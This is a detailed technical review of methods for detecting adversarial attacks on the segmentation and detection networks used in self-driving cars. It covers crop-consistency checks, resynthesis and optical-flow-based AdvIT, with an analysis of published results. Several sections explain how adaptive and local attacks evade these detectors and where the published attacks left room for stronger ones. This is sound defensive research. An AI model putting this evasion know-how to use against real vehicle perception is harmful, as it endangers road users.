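# Detecting adversarial frames in driving video with optical flow and spatial consistency

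## What a consistency check compares, and how it is judged

A consistency check is a way to detect tampered camera images without knowing the correct labels. A perception network, the part of a driving system that turns pixels into labels such as "road" or "car", processes two views of roughly the same scene, and a small program measures how closely the two outputs agree. The views may be neighbouring frames of a video or two overlapping pieces of one frame. The outputs should nearly match on ordinary footage, but they often disagree when somebody has altered the image to mislead the network, and this mismatch can trigger an alarm.

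A network processing video from a car's forward camera might correctly label several cars ahead in one frame, then label the whole street as empty road in the next. At a common video rate, the frames are a thirtieth of a second apart. A car at 50 km/h travels less than half a metre in that time, so the street cannot have cleared, and one of the two outputs must be wrong. This is clear even if no person has labelled the frames. Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2018) produced a similar error in *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation* by altering driving images so that a network's output matched a different street scene with no cars.

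### Ways of altering the image

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, often small, chosen to make a network give a wrong output. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the usual definition, in which the perturbation changes the network's answer but not a human's, and the altered image stays within a fixed distance of the original as a human would perceive it.

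The arrangement of a perturbation matters far more than its magnitude. In *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017) added barely visible perturbations to photographs, and one network's accuracy fell from 65.49 to 4.09 on a scale of 0 to 100 (mIoU, explained below). When they randomly shuffled the perturbations before adding them, accuracy was 65.47.

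Three recipes for computing such perturbations come up again and again in this literature:

- DAG (Dense Adversary Generation), the method of Xie and colleagues, picks a wrong class for every pixel and nudges the image, round after round, to raise the score of the wrong class and lower that of the right one. It works only on the pixels that the network still gets right.
- Houdini, from Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017), in *Houdini*, aims at the accuracy measure itself. Measures like mIoU have no usable gradient (no slope to follow), so the attack follows a smooth stand-in that stays close to the measure.
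- PGD (projected gradient descent), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put forward as the strongest attack using gradients alone, takes repeated small steps that increase the network's error. After each step it pulls the image back inside the allowed distance from the original. It remains the standard benchmark attack according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

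In their basic form, all three spread faint noise over the whole image. A targeted attack aims at one chosen output, such as the carless street or the "Hello Kitty" cartoon that Xiao and colleagues also used, while an untargeted attack only has to cause errors of any kind. Untargeted attacks need smaller pixel changes. To halve a segmentation network's accuracy on street scenes, Cisse and colleagues needed a pixel change about twice as large for the targeted version of Houdini as for the untargeted one. When they let both versions run to the end, the targeted change was about four times as large.

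The choice of target also affects how hard the attack is to detect. Replacing the street with a cartoon changes nearly every pixel, and the cartoon would probably be disrupted when the view shifts. Real attackers might aim for smaller changes. *Semantically Stealthy Adversarial Attacks Against Segmentation Models* (2022) includes an attack type called "vanishing into the context", which explicitly aims to leave the other labels undamaged. A detector that catches every cartoon might miss this kind of attack.

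An attacker can also restrict the noise to part of the image, such as the pixels of one car. *Consistent Semantic Attacks on Optical Flow* (2022) points out that this may still alter the predictions for other pixels, because a network's prediction for each pixel depends partly on the pixels around it.

An adversarial patch is a perturbation confined to one region of the image. It is visible and often printable, so an attacker can hang it on a wall or a billboard without access to the car's software. *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* covers both digital and physical patches. *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement* (2024) includes tests with IPatch, an attack that changes the labels of places far from the patch to a category the attacker chooses. A patch stretches the definition above because a passer-by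 can easily see it, though it doesn't make them mistake the road for something else.

Attackers can also interfere with the camera, which spoils the image before any software receives it. The frame may be blurred or have coloured stripes across it. The survey by Chattopadhyay and colleagues lists attacks that use light, the camera or sound as physical attacks, including an acoustic attack on vehicle detection. Such interference need not be faint, and it can last for many frames, which matters for any detector that relies on the previous frame being clean.

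### Labels, boxes and motion

Semantic segmentation assigns a class (road, car, pedestrian) to every pixel. Object detection produces a short list of labelled boxes around the objects in an image. Because the outputs differ in form, consistency checks on them need different measures of agreement.

The crop check takes two overlapping crops of one frame and compares their segmentations in the region they share. Comparing successive frames is harder because the scene moves between them, so a pixel-by-pixel comparison would show a disagreement along the edge of every passing car.

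Optical flow estimates how far each pixel moved between two frames. *Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos* (2019) calls this dense flow, as opposed to flow for a few selected points. *Hiding Faces in Plain Sight* (2024) explains that the algorithms assume a point on an object keeps its brightness from one frame to the next. Headlights and reflections, for instance, violate this assumption. Imperfections in the algorithms can also introduce artifacts.

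Warping then moves the pixels or labels of one frame along the flow to predict another frame. Here is a row of eight pixels, with R for road and C for car. The car moves two pixels to the right and the road stays still:

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous labels | R | R | C | C | R | R | R | R |
| Flow | 0 | 0 | +2 | +2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted labels | R | R | ? | ? | C | C | R | R |

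The car moves to pixels 5 and 6 and covers the road there. Pixels 3 and 4 now show road that the car was hiding in the earlier frame, so that frame has no label for them. A practical method has to fill in such pixels or leave them out. If the network now labels all eight pixels as road, its labels will differ from the prediction at pixels 5 and 6, where the car should be.

The same method works on the image instead of the labels. In *AdvIT*, Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2019) warp an earlier frame to create a pseudo frame, an image of the current moment, and run the network on that as well. The basic idea also applies outside segmentation. *Identifying and Resisting Adversarial Videos Using Temporal Consistency* (2019) applies temporal consistency between adjacent frames to video classification, where the output is one label for a whole video.

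### Measuring agreement

The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together. It is 1 for identical regions and 0 for regions that don't overlap. For example, if two boxes are each 40 pixels wide and 20 high, and one is shifted 10 pixels sideways from the other, they share 30 × 20 = 600 pixels and together cover 800 + 800 − 600 = 1,000, so their IoU is 0.6.

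For segmentation one computes the IoU of each class separately and takes the mean over classes, which gives mIoU. Say crops A and B share 1,000 pixels. Crop A's segmentation labels 600 of them road and 400 car. Crop B's segmentation is the same except that 50 of the road pixels have become car:

- road: 550 pixels in common, 600 together, IoU 0.917
- car: 400 in common, 450 together, IoU 0.889
- mean: about 0.90

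Suppose instead that 500 pixels change from road to car. The IoU is then 100/600 (0.167) for road and 400/900 (0.444) for car, so the mIoU drops to about 0.31. Any threshold between 0.31 and 0.90 would separate the two cases.

The score can depend on whether the average includes a class that appears in only one crop. If crop B misses the car and labels all 1,000 pixels road, road has an IoU of 0.6 and car has 0. The mean is 0.3 if the car class is counted and 0.6 if it is left out. Xiao and colleagues divide by the number of classes "appearing in both" regions, which seems to allow either reading.

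An average can also hide the loss of a small object. Suppose a shared region has ten classes, including 100,000 road pixels and 10,000 car pixels, and one car of 2,000 pixels is labelled as road. The IoU falls to 0.8 for cars and 0.98 for road but stays at 1 for the other eight classes, so the mIoU is still about 0.98, higher than in the harmless-looking 50-pixel case above. A global score therefore suits attacks that change the whole scene, but its value against the removal of one road user is much less clear.

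In this field, mIoU is used to measure both a network's accuracy, by comparing its output with human annotation, and its self-agreement, by comparing two of its outputs with each other. The second comparison needs no annotation. One of the networks that Xiao and colleagues tested had an accuracy of only 54.5 on clean driving images from one dataset. Such a network can give a pixel the same wrong label in both crops, so its self-agreement can be perfect even where its labels are wrong.

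### From a score to an alarm

Clean frames never agree perfectly, so a consistency check needs a threshold for how much disagreement to allow. Researchers usually run the check on frames known to be clean and set the threshold near the lowest agreement scores. Xiao and colleagues used the lowest agreement they had seen on clean images for one dataset, and for another they chose the threshold that kept accuracy on clean images above 95%.

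Three metrics describe a detector's performance at a fixed threshold. Recall is the share of attacked frames that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of clean frames that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged frames that were attacked, and unlike the other two, it depends on how common attacks are.

AUC is the probability that the detector scores a random attacked input as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. It is convenient for comparing methods because it doesn't require a threshold. A detector in a car does need one, and it will process thousands of clean frames, each of which could trigger a false alarm.

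Suppose that 1 clean frame in 100 scores worse than every attacked frame, and the other 99 score better than every attacked frame. The AUC is an excellent 0.99, but any threshold that catches all the attacks also flags that 1% of clean frames. At 30 frames a second, that is 1,080 false alarms an hour, or about one every three seconds. A threshold that only just met the 95% standard could produce up to 5,400 an hour.

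A detector with a reported AUC of 100% could still raise many false alarms. Xiao and colleagues give whole percentages, so 99.5% would presumably appear as 100%, and in the unfavourable case just described, the missing half per cent would mean 540 false alarms an hour. Even if a detector flags none of 500 clean images, its true false positive rate could be as high as about 0.6% (at 95% confidence, treating the images as independent). Fewer than one false alarm per hour of driving would require a rate below 1 in 108,000.

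Precision drops the most, because attacks are presumably rare. Suppose an hour of driving video, at 30 frames per second, contains one ten-second attack. A detector that catches all 300 attacked frames and has a 1% false positive rate would also flag about 1,077 clean frames, so only 22% of its alarms would be real. On a test set that is half attacked and half clean, the same detector would have a precision of 99%.

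Waiting for several alarms in a row would reduce false alarms, but probably by less than a calculation that treats frames as independent suggests. Neighbouring frames look alike, so a condition that causes a false alarm in one, such as a tunnel exit, is likely to cause one in the next. The average number of flagged frames stays the same, but they arrive in bursts.

### Cityscapes and BDD100K

Much of the test material comes from two collections of driving footage, Cityscapes and BDD100K. Cityscapes contains street scenes, mostly from German cities, at 2,048 by 1,024 pixels. Annotators labelled every pixel in one frame of each 30-frame clip, and the neighbouring frames are available without those labels. BDD100K consists of 100,000 clips from American roads, each about 40 seconds long, at 1,280 by 720 pixels and 30 frames a second. Annotators drew boxes around the objects in one frame per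 clip and labelled every pixel in a set of 10,000 images. Xiao and colleagues used 19 segmentation classes for both datasets.

A consistency check doesn't need the missing labels, because it compares outputs with each other. The Cityscapes validation set, however, is too small to establish a rate of one false alarm per hour. Its 500 clips contain 15,000 frames, or a little over eight minutes of video at 30 frames a second. BDD100K, with more than 1,000 hours of video, is large enough in principle, provided the detector runs on the clips and not only on the annotated frames.

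## Overlapping crops of one frame: the 2018 segmentation check

The crop check needs only one frame, so it can run on a still photograph or the first frame of a video. When Xiao and colleagues proposed it in 2018, they knew of no earlier method for detecting attacks on segmentation networks.

### The algorithm

The detector processes each frame as follows:

1. Cut out a square crop of 512 by 512 pixels at a random position.
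2. Cut out a second crop of the same size, shifted to the right by a random distance of 32 to 64 pixels and down by another.
3. Run the segmentation network on each crop separately, as if it were a whole image.
4. Compute the mIoU between the two sets of labels on the region that both crops share.
5. Repeat this for K pairs of crops and average the K values.
6. Flag the frame if the average falls below a threshold.

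The shift is small compared with the crop, so the shared region makes up 77 to 88% of each crop. One crop covers an eighth of a full-size Cityscapes frame, so one pair tests only about a tenth of the frame. Xiao and colleagues tried K = 1, 5, 10 and 50 pairs.

The paper's description is slightly ambiguous because the pseudocode averages the K values before applying the threshold, while the text describes comparing each shared region with the threshold. Averaging seems the more natural reading, since the pseudocode returns a single number per image.

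If the threshold is the lowest agreement measured on clean images, adding more clean images can lower it but never raise it, so a longer calibration makes the detector more lenient. A single clean frame with unusually low agreement could set the threshold for all the others.

Xiao and colleagues trained their networks on 512-pixel crops, so the detector's crops were the kind of input the networks already handled well. The researchers avoided much smaller crops because these reduce accuracy even on clean images. When they instead drew the crop size at random between 384 and 512 pixels, the results hardly changed.

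### Why the crops of an attacked frame disagree

A segmentation network labels each pixel partly by its surroundings, often over a wide area. A grey pixel near lane markings and a kerb is probably road, while one near windows is probably part of a wall.

An attacker exploits the same dependence on surrounding pixels. The noise that turns a car pixel into "road" lies partly on the pixels around it, and the attacker tuned it with all of them present, but a crop removes some. Cropping also removes context from clean images, but a partly visible car still looks like a car. Tuned noise is more fragile. Xie and colleagues showed this by shuffling their perturbations, which almost eliminated the effect.

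This alone doesn't guarantee a low score. The check only works if the perturbation partly fails inside the crops, and fails differently in each. If the perturbation stopped working completely in both crops, both would get the correct labels. Those labels would match, and the frame would pass even though the network's output for the whole frame was wrong, because the algorithm never compares a crop with the whole-frame output. If the perturbation worked perfectly in both crops, both would get the attacker's labels, which would also match.

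In an example published by Xiao and colleagues, one of the tested attacks did not survive cropping. The attack's target, called "Pure", gives every pixel the same randomly chosen class. If the attack had survived, both crops would have come out in that single class and their mIoU would have been 1, but it was 0.05.

Here are all the example values they give, each for one pair of crops on Cityscapes:

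| Image | mIoU on the shared region |
|---|---|
| Clean | 0.70 |
| DAG, single-class target | 0.05 |
| DAG, cartoon target | 0.09 |
| Houdini, single-class target | 0.05 |
| Houdini, cartoon target | 0.08 |

The clean pair's score of 0.70 is lower than one might expect. The mean gives every class the same weight, so a few thin poles with ragged edges can lower it a lot even when the road and the sky match almost exactly. The score is still far above the attacked pair's 0.09. However, these five images are illustrations, and are too few to establish how widely the clean and attacked scores vary.

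The segmentations of two crops can differ greatly even when the crops share about 80% of their content, which is a little surprising. The loss of surrounding context may be only part of the reason. DRN, one of the two networks tested, internally shrinks the image to an eighth of its resolution, so a shift that isn't a multiple of eight pixels also changes which pixels the network groups together. Finely tuned noise could be sensitive to that change. Xiao and colleagues did not separate the two effects.

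Before building the detector, they looked at the same phenomenon pixel by pixel. For a pixel m, they drew K random crops that all contained it, segmented each one, and counted how often the pixel received each class. Dividing by K gives V_m[j], the share of crops in which pixel m was labelled as class j. The disagreement is then the entropy

H(m) = −Σ_j V_m[j] log V_m[j]

If all ten crops label the pixel as road, the entropy is 0. If nine label it as road and one as pavement, the entropy is 0.33 (using natural logarithms), and if five choose each label, it is 0.69.

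On clean images, the high entropy values lay along object boundaries, where it is hard to tell which side a pixel belongs to. Attacked images had higher entropy overall. The evidence is heatmaps for a handful of images, with no averages over a dataset. The heatmaps also show where in the frame the labels are unstable, which the final detector cannot do because it outputs only one number per frame.

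### Results on ordinary attacks

The tests used two networks, DRN (dilated residual network, 16.4 million parameters) and DLA (deep layer aggregation, 18.1 million). For each dataset and network, Xiao and colleagues made 500 attacked images with DAG and Houdini. The "Hello Kitty" cartoon was a target on both datasets, along with the single-class map on Cityscapes and the street without cars on BDD100K.

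With one pair of crops on Cityscapes, the AUC was 91 to 94% for DRN and 96 to 98% for DLA. With five or more pairs, it was 100% in every case.

A single pair of crops did slightly better on BDD100K, with an AUC of 95 to 100%. This may be because BDD100K frames are smaller, so a 512-pixel crop covers 28% of the picture instead of 12.5%. With five or more pairs, the AUC was 100% for DRN and 98 to 100% for DLA. The lower DLA figures came from Houdini attacks, for which the AUC was still 99% with 50 pairs.

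DLA's accuracy on BDD100K was only 46.3, so the check worked almost perfectly on a network that was wrong quite often.

Three more targets were the text "ECCV 2018", 19 coloured stripes (one for each class), and a map made by shifting every class number by a constant. With five or more pairs, the AUC was at least 99% on both datasets.

The DRN results that Xiao and colleagues list for BDD100K with random crop sizes are unreliable. They are identical to the corresponding Cityscapes results, including the error margins, and appear under the Cityscapes targets, probably because of a copying error. This doesn't affect the main BDD100K results, which used a fixed crop size.

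The greater limitation is that every target replaces the labels of the whole frame. Even the most realistic target, the street without cars, came from a different photograph, so the attacker also had to change the labels for the road, the buildings and the sky.

### Blur as a rival check

Xiao and colleagues compared the crop check with a simpler method. They blurred the frame, segmented both the blurred and original frames, and computed the mIoU between the two outputs. They call this a scale check, but the operation is a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 0.5, 3 or 5 pixels.

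On ordinary attacks, blur did about as well as 50 pairs of crops. With a standard deviation of 3, its AUC was 100% for both networks on both datasets. Blur needs just one extra segmentation, so there would be little reason to use the crops if attackers never adapted.

The methods' results diverged once the attacker knew about them. To attack the blur check, Xiao and colleagues added the blur to the network as a new first layer and computed the perturbation through it. The table shows the AUC for DRN on Cityscapes. Ranges cover DAG and Houdini, and in the column for ordinary attacks they also cover both targets.

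| Check | Ordinary attacks | Adaptive, single-class target | Adaptive, cartoon target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, 0.5 pixels | 95–100% | 100% | 67–78% |
| Blur, 3 pixels | 100% | 97–100% | 0% |
| Blur, 5 pixels | 100% | 71–100% | 0% |
| One pair of crops | 91–94% | 92–98% | 94% |
| Five or more pairs | 100% | 100% | 100% |

An AUC of 0% is worse than guessing. It means that essentially every attacked image looked less suspicious than every clean one, because its output changed less under blur. In principle, a defender could instead flag frames whose outputs agree too well, but an attacker who knew this could presumably stop earlier and aim for a normal level of agreement.

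On BDD100K, the adaptive attack worked best when its target was the carless street. For DRN, the blur check's AUC fell to 31% (DAG) and 1% (Houdini) at a standard deviation of 3, and to 8% and 0% at 5. This failure matters more than the failure with the cartoon target because the carless street is the target closest to a real danger.

The AUC in the single-class column is surprisingly high, mostly near 100%. If the adaptive attack had turned both the original and the blurred frame into one uniform class, the two outputs would have matched perfectly and the AUC would have been close to 0%. The attack therefore failed for this target on at least one version of the frame. A high AUC under an adaptive attack can mean that the detector is good or that the attack is poor, and the same doubt applies to the crop check.

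### The adaptive attack on the crop check

Xiao and colleagues tested the crop check against an attacker who had full access to the network and knew everything about the detector except the random crop positions it would draw. The attacker alters the frame to bring the network's output for the whole frame closer to the target map, and its outputs for K random crops closer to the matching parts of that map, where K is the number of crops the defender uses.

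The attacker picks K new random crops at every step, which comes to 15,000 crops over 300 steps with K = 50. The main text could be read as saying that the attacker picks K crops once and keeps them, but the pseudocode draws the random positions inside the loop. Keeping the same crops would make the attack weak, because the noise could fit those crops and fail on the defender's.

The attack failed on Cityscapes, where the AUC was 100% with five or more pairs for both networks. On BDD100K, the AUC with 50 pairs was 99 to 100% for DRN and 93 to 100% for DLA. The 93% came from Houdini with the cartoon target, where the AUC was 95% with one pair, 96% with five or ten, and 93% with 50. Extra pairs didn't help the defender there, perhaps because the attacker also got extra crops, but this is only one setting and the differences are small.

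Xiao and colleagues suggest that the randomness protects the check because there are so many possible crops. On a full-size Cityscapes frame, their selection rule allows more than 600 million pairs of crops. But crops that differ by a few pixels have almost the same content, so an attacker only needs to try enough of them to find noise that works in most positions.

The attack redrew the crops, which was the right approach against a random defence, and the allowed perturbation was generous. The bound was a typical change of 0.06 per colour value, where black is 0 and white is 1, or about 15 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Xiao and colleagues say that anything larger is already very visible. They call the bound an L2 distance, which normally means a total over all pixels, but their formula divides by the number of values. Without that division, a bound of 0.06 would allow almost no change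 to an image with six million colour values.

The weaknesses are in how the attack searched for its noise:

- **The DAG version ignored most of the crops' errors.** As the pseudocode is written, a crop contributes only at pixels that still miss the target in the whole-frame output. Once the whole frame shows the target label at a pixel, nothing pushes the crops to show it too. Ordinary attacks fooled at least 96% of the pixels in the transfer tests described below, so towards the end there would be little left to correct. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, this version hardly attacked the detector at all. The Houdini version doesn't have this restriction.
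- **Neither version aimed at the detector's score.** The detector measures whether two crops agree. The attacker instead tried to make every crop match a cartoon or a uniform map, which is a much harder task. It would be enough for the crops to agree on something, and they could agree on the correct labels while only the whole-frame output was wrong.
- **The search was short.** It stopped after about 300 steps, roughly three times the average for an ordinary attack. Each step had to satisfy up to 51 views of the image instead of one.

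Xiao and colleagues also plotted the agreement between attacked crops as the attack went on, and it was still low after 200 steps. Their attack didn't find a solution, but one may still exist. They add that a larger K makes the attack require much more computation. The computation should grow roughly in proportion to K, which would be a serious obstacle to someone altering live video at 30 frames a second, but less of one to someone designing a printed patch, who has to do it only once.

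The adaptive test is good evidence that the crop check is harder to evade than blur, but much weaker evidence that a determined attacker couldn't evade it, even with the whole-frame targets on which the detector works best.

All of this assumes that the attacker has a copy of the network. Xiao and colleagues trained three DRN networks with the same design but different starting weights, and images altered to fool one had little effect on the other two, though such attacks carried over well between image classifiers. An attacker without access to the car's own network might have trouble fooling it even with no detector running. The transfer measurement left out the 13 classes with the lowest IoU, so for the cartoon target it covers only six of the 19.

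### Image resynthesis: a retest with whole-frame attacks

The first retest came a year later, in *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis* (Lis, Nakka and colleagues, 2019), which presented a rival method. The method was mainly meant to find objects that a segmentation network has never learned, such as lost cargo on a road. A second network, the generator, creates a street scene from the predicted labels alone, and a program compares this image with the real frame. If the labels are right, the two look alike. If a car is labeled "road", the generator draws road in its place, and the two images differ there.

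The detector describes both images with HOG (histogram of oriented gradients), a classic method that records the directions of edges in each small area, and measures the distance between the two descriptions. A logistic regression trained on clean and attacked examples then uses this distance to detect attacks. The crop check, by contrast, needs only clean images to set its threshold.

Lis and colleagues tested both methods on two other networks, Bayesian SegNet and PSPNet, using the DAG and Houdini attacks. The attacks had two targets, the single-class map and a shift of all the class numbers. For the crop check, they used 50 pairs of 256-pixel crops, the size that worked best in their own trials, on frames of 1,024 by 512 pixels. Each crop covers an eighth of the frame, as a 512-pixel crop does on a full-size Cityscapes frame.

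| Dataset | Network | Crop check, AUC | Resynthesis, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | Bayesian SegNet | 98–100% | 98–100% |
| Cityscapes | PSPNet | 90–100% | 99–100% |
| BDD100K | Bayesian SegNet | 98–100% | 90–100% |
| BDD100K | PSPNet | 92–100% | 95–100% |

On Cityscapes, resynthesis did better than the crop check in five of the eight combinations of network, attack and target, and tied in the other three. On BDD100K, the crop check did better in five of eight. The resynthesis generator was trained only on Cityscapes, which may explain the difference. Lis and colleagues call the two methods comparable on BDD100K.

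This is fairly good news for the crop check. Other researchers, using their own code and different networks, got results only slightly worse than the original ones, even though they had an interest in showing that their own method was better. With 50 pairs, Xiao and colleagues had never measured less than 99% on ordinary attacks, but here the AUC fell to 90% in one case (PSPNet, DAG, shifted classes).

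Lis and colleagues argue that their detector is hard to attack because the edge comparison has no usable gradient. They report no adaptive attack to test this, and the argument isn't very reassuring, since Houdini works around the same lack of a usable gradient in mIoU.

Their attacks still changed the whole frame and targeted all of its labels. Neither method had yet been tested against an attacker with a smaller goal.

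### Indirect local attacks

Nakka and Salzmann (2019), two members of the same group, then ran this test in *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*. They designed attacks that change one part of the image to alter the labels in another. For example, an attacker might put a sticker on a building to make the cars in front of it disappear from the output.

The attacker chooses two areas that don't overlap. The perturbation may only change pixels in area M, and its purpose is to change the labels in area F. In the targeted version, the attacker looks for the perturbation that minimizes

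Σ_{j in F} J(t_j, f_j) + Σ_{j not in F} J(y_j, f_j)

Here f_j is the network's output at pixel j, t_j is the false label the attacker wants, y_j is the label the network gave before the attack, and J is the cross-entropy error. The first sum pushes the labels in F towards the false ones. The second is meant to preserve the labels outside F, and pixels there kept their labels about 98% of the time.

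In most experiments, F contained road users such as cars, people and bicycles, and the false label was that of the nearest background, so a car in front of a building might be labeled "building". Nakka and Salzmann used PGD with at most 100 steps on 150 Cityscapes images in which vehicles took up at least 8% of the picture. Smaller or more distant vehicles are therefore mostly missing from the targeted tests.

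The attack worked best on networks that use a wide context. When the attacker could change all of the background, PSPNet, PSANet and DANet gave the false label to about 90% of the road-user pixels. FCN, an older and simpler design, did so for about 61%.

The gap grew when the perturbation had to stay at least 100 pixels away from the road users. The attack still changed 65% of the road users' pixels to the false label for PSANet, 60% for PSPNet and 43% for DANet, but only 3% for DRN and 0% for FCN. Using more of the surroundings generally makes a segmentation network more accurate, but it also lets noise in one place affect labels in another.

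One of two further variants searches for the most effective places to attack by dividing the background into blocks of 60 by 120 pixels and penalizing each block used. Nakka and Salzmann call this attack "adaptive" because it adapts to the image, but it isn't designed to evade a detector. When limited to 5% of the background, it still made PSANet give the false label to 44% of road-user pixels.

The other variant places a single rectangle of noise in the centre of the picture to change labels everywhere. The rectangle is computed once from 100 images and then used on 400 others. A rectangle covering 2.3% of the picture changed 60% of all labels for PSANet, but only 4 to 11% for the other networks in the main comparison.

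### How the crop check did against local attacks

Nakka and Salzmann ran the crop check on these attacks, again with 50 pairs of 256-pixel crops. They compared it with resynthesis and with their own detector, which uses the network's internal features. That detector learns the typical features of each class, measures the Mahalanobis distance (which accounts for the features' normal spread) from each pixel's features to the nearest class, and passes the distances to a logistic regression. The table gives the range of the AUC over FCN, PSPNet, PSANet and DANet.

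| Attack | Crop check | Resynthesis | Feature distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise everywhere, all labels targeted | 89–100% | 100% | 94–100% |
| Central rectangle, all labels targeted | 65–71% | 63–100% | 92–100% |
| Noise on all the background, road users targeted | 57–61% | 69–76% | 90–100% |
| Noise on selected blocks, road users targeted | 50–59% | 65–82% | 87–100% |

The whole-frame result agrees reasonably well with the earlier tests, so the low figures below it are unlikely to come from a faulty copy of the method. The crop check performed close to chance against the attacks on road users, and scored exactly 50% for PSANet with selected blocks.

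Nakka and Salzmann explain this by saying that the agreement between crops stays close to its clean level when an attack is local. Following a single car through the algorithm extends their explanation. The two crops lie only a few dozen pixels apart, so both usually contain the car and much the same part of the perturbed background. If the attack works in the crops, the network labels the car as background in both, and the labels agree. If the crops leave out most of the perturbed background, the network probably labels the car correctly in both, and the labels agree again. The labels would be most likely to disagree when an important part of the noise lies in the narrow strip that only one crop contains.

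Even then, averaging over all the pairs dilutes the disagreement. On a full-size Cityscapes frame, a small car near the centre would lie in the overlap of about 16 of the 50 crop pairs. If the disagreement lowered the mIoU of each of those pairs from 0.70 to 0.60, the average over all 50 would fall only to about 0.67, and many clean frames probably score lower than that.

The central rectangle is the more surprising case because it changed most of PSANet's labels in the frame, yet the crop check reached only 65%. This is probably because the check never uses the whole-frame output. If the crops were placed at random, a little under half would contain no part of the rectangle. The network would label these crops normally, so their labels would agree with each other even though the whole-frame labels, which the car uses, were wrong. Comparing each crop's labels with the same region of the whole-frame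 output might catch this attack, but neither Xiao and colleagues nor Nakka and Salzmann report testing this.

More detailed results suggest that the strength of the noise matters as well. In one series, Nakka and Salzmann attacked PSPNet through the background with different amounts of noise. The share of wrongly labelled pixels was 14% in all three cases below:

| Largest change to a pixel value (scale 0 to 1) | Crop check, AUC | Resynthesis, AUC |
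|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 48% | 76% |
| 0.05 | 52% | 77% |
| 0.20 | 88% | 78% |

Resynthesis depends on the labels, so its score hardly changed. The crop check improved only when the noise became strong, presumably because strong noise also disturbs the labels inside the crops. PSANet and DANet showed the same pattern. This is bad for the defender, because the attacker gains nothing from stronger noise. A change of 0.01, less than three steps on the 0 to 255 scale, already did as much damage.

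The strength of the noise may also help explain why the whole-frame results were slightly lower here than in 2018. The noise in these whole-frame attacks typically changes each value by about 2 to 4 steps out of 255. The crop check reached 100% only on FCN, the network that needed the strongest noise, but four networks are too few to be sure of the connection.

Small differences between the rows mean little, because the main results and the appendix sometimes differ for what appear to be the same settings. With the central rectangle, for example, the crop check's AUC for DANet is 67% in one and 80% in the other. The test sets may also have been small. Nakka and Salzmann kept 20% of their data for testing, and if this applied to the 150 images with large vehicles, only about 30 clean images remained. With so few, an AUC of 57% couldn't be distinguished from chance, and even if the figure were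 accurate, it would be too low for a useful detector.

The feature-distance detector did much better, but its regression had the advantage of training on attacked images, while the crop check needed only clean ones. This result doesn't show how well it would work against a kind of attack missing from its training, or against an attacker who knew about the detector.

The two retests aren't independent of each other either. Nakka and Salzmann also co-wrote the resynthesis paper, and both times they compared the crop check with a method of their own. They also didn't run their local attacks against the check on DRN or DLA, the networks Xiao and colleagues designed it for. DRN was among the harder networks to fool from a distance, so a local attack on it might need stronger noise, which could make the attack easier to detect.

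The networks in these three papers date from 2015 to 2019. Segmentation networks built on transformers, in which distant parts of an image can influence each other directly, became common later. Going by the pattern Nakka and Salzmann found, such networks could be more vulnerable to local attacks, but a network's design also affects how it responds to cropping. The AUC figures from 2018 and 2019 therefore can't be applied to a network from 2024 or later without a new test, for either whole-frame or local attacks.

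## Rebuilding the current frame from earlier ones: AdvIT

In the crop check, both crops come from the same altered frame, so both may contain the attacker's noise. A year later, Xiao and colleagues published AdvIT, a detector for video that rebuilds the current frame from earlier ones. The perception network then processes both the rebuilt copy and the actual frame. If the attacker altered only the current frame, the copy contains none of the altered pixels, and the network should label it correctly.

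### From earlier frames to one score

For each new frame, the detector goes through these steps:

1. Take the k frames before the current one. The tests used k = 1, 3 and 5.
2. Estimate the optical flow between each of these frames and the current one. Xiao and colleagues used FlowNet 2.0, a neural network that takes two frames and outputs a horizontal and a vertical displacement for every pixel.
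3. Add a small random number to the displacements.
4. Warp each earlier frame along its noisy flow, which gives k pseudo frames.
5. Run the perception network on the pseudo frames and on the real frame.
6. Measure how well the outputs for the pseudo frames agree with the output for the real frame, and flag the frame if they agree too little.

In symbols, the pseudo frame made from the i-th previous frame is

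X̂_i = warp(R(X_{t−i}, X_t) + α, X_{t−i})

Here X_t is the current frame, X_{t−i} is the earlier one, R is the flow estimator and α is the random noise. The current frame appears only as an input to R, so it influences where the earlier pixels go but contributes no pixels of its own.

The random noise is meant to counter attackers who know about the detector. They can copy the flow estimator, but the noise keeps them from predicting the exact pseudo frame.

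At 30 frames a second, five frames cover a sixth of a second. A car at 50 km/h travels about 2.3 metres in that time, so most of the scene is still in view. The first frame of a video has no predecessor, so AdvIT can't check it. With k = 5, AdvIT runs the perception network six times per frame instead of once and also computes five flow estimates. Xiao and colleagues put the detection time at about 0.03 to 0.4 seconds.

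### Scoring boxes

For segmentation, AdvIT measures agreement as the mIoU between the two label maps, as in the crop check. Lists of boxes require a different measure because the two lists may differ in length and order.

Xiao and colleagues take each box that the network finds in the pseudo frame and compute its IoU with every box in the real frame. They keep the highest value for each pseudo-frame box and average these values. The comparison ignores the class labels. (Their pseudocode appears to swap the two list lengths in its loops, but the accompanying text is clear.)

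Suppose the pseudo frame contains two cars and a pedestrian, none of them overlapping. The table shows the score for four possible outputs on the real frame:

| Boxes found in the real frame | Car 1, best IoU | Car 2, best IoU | Pedestrian, best IoU | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same three objects | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Pedestrian missing | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.58 |
| Pedestrian labelled "traffic sign", same box | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
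| The same three and a truck that doesn't exist | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

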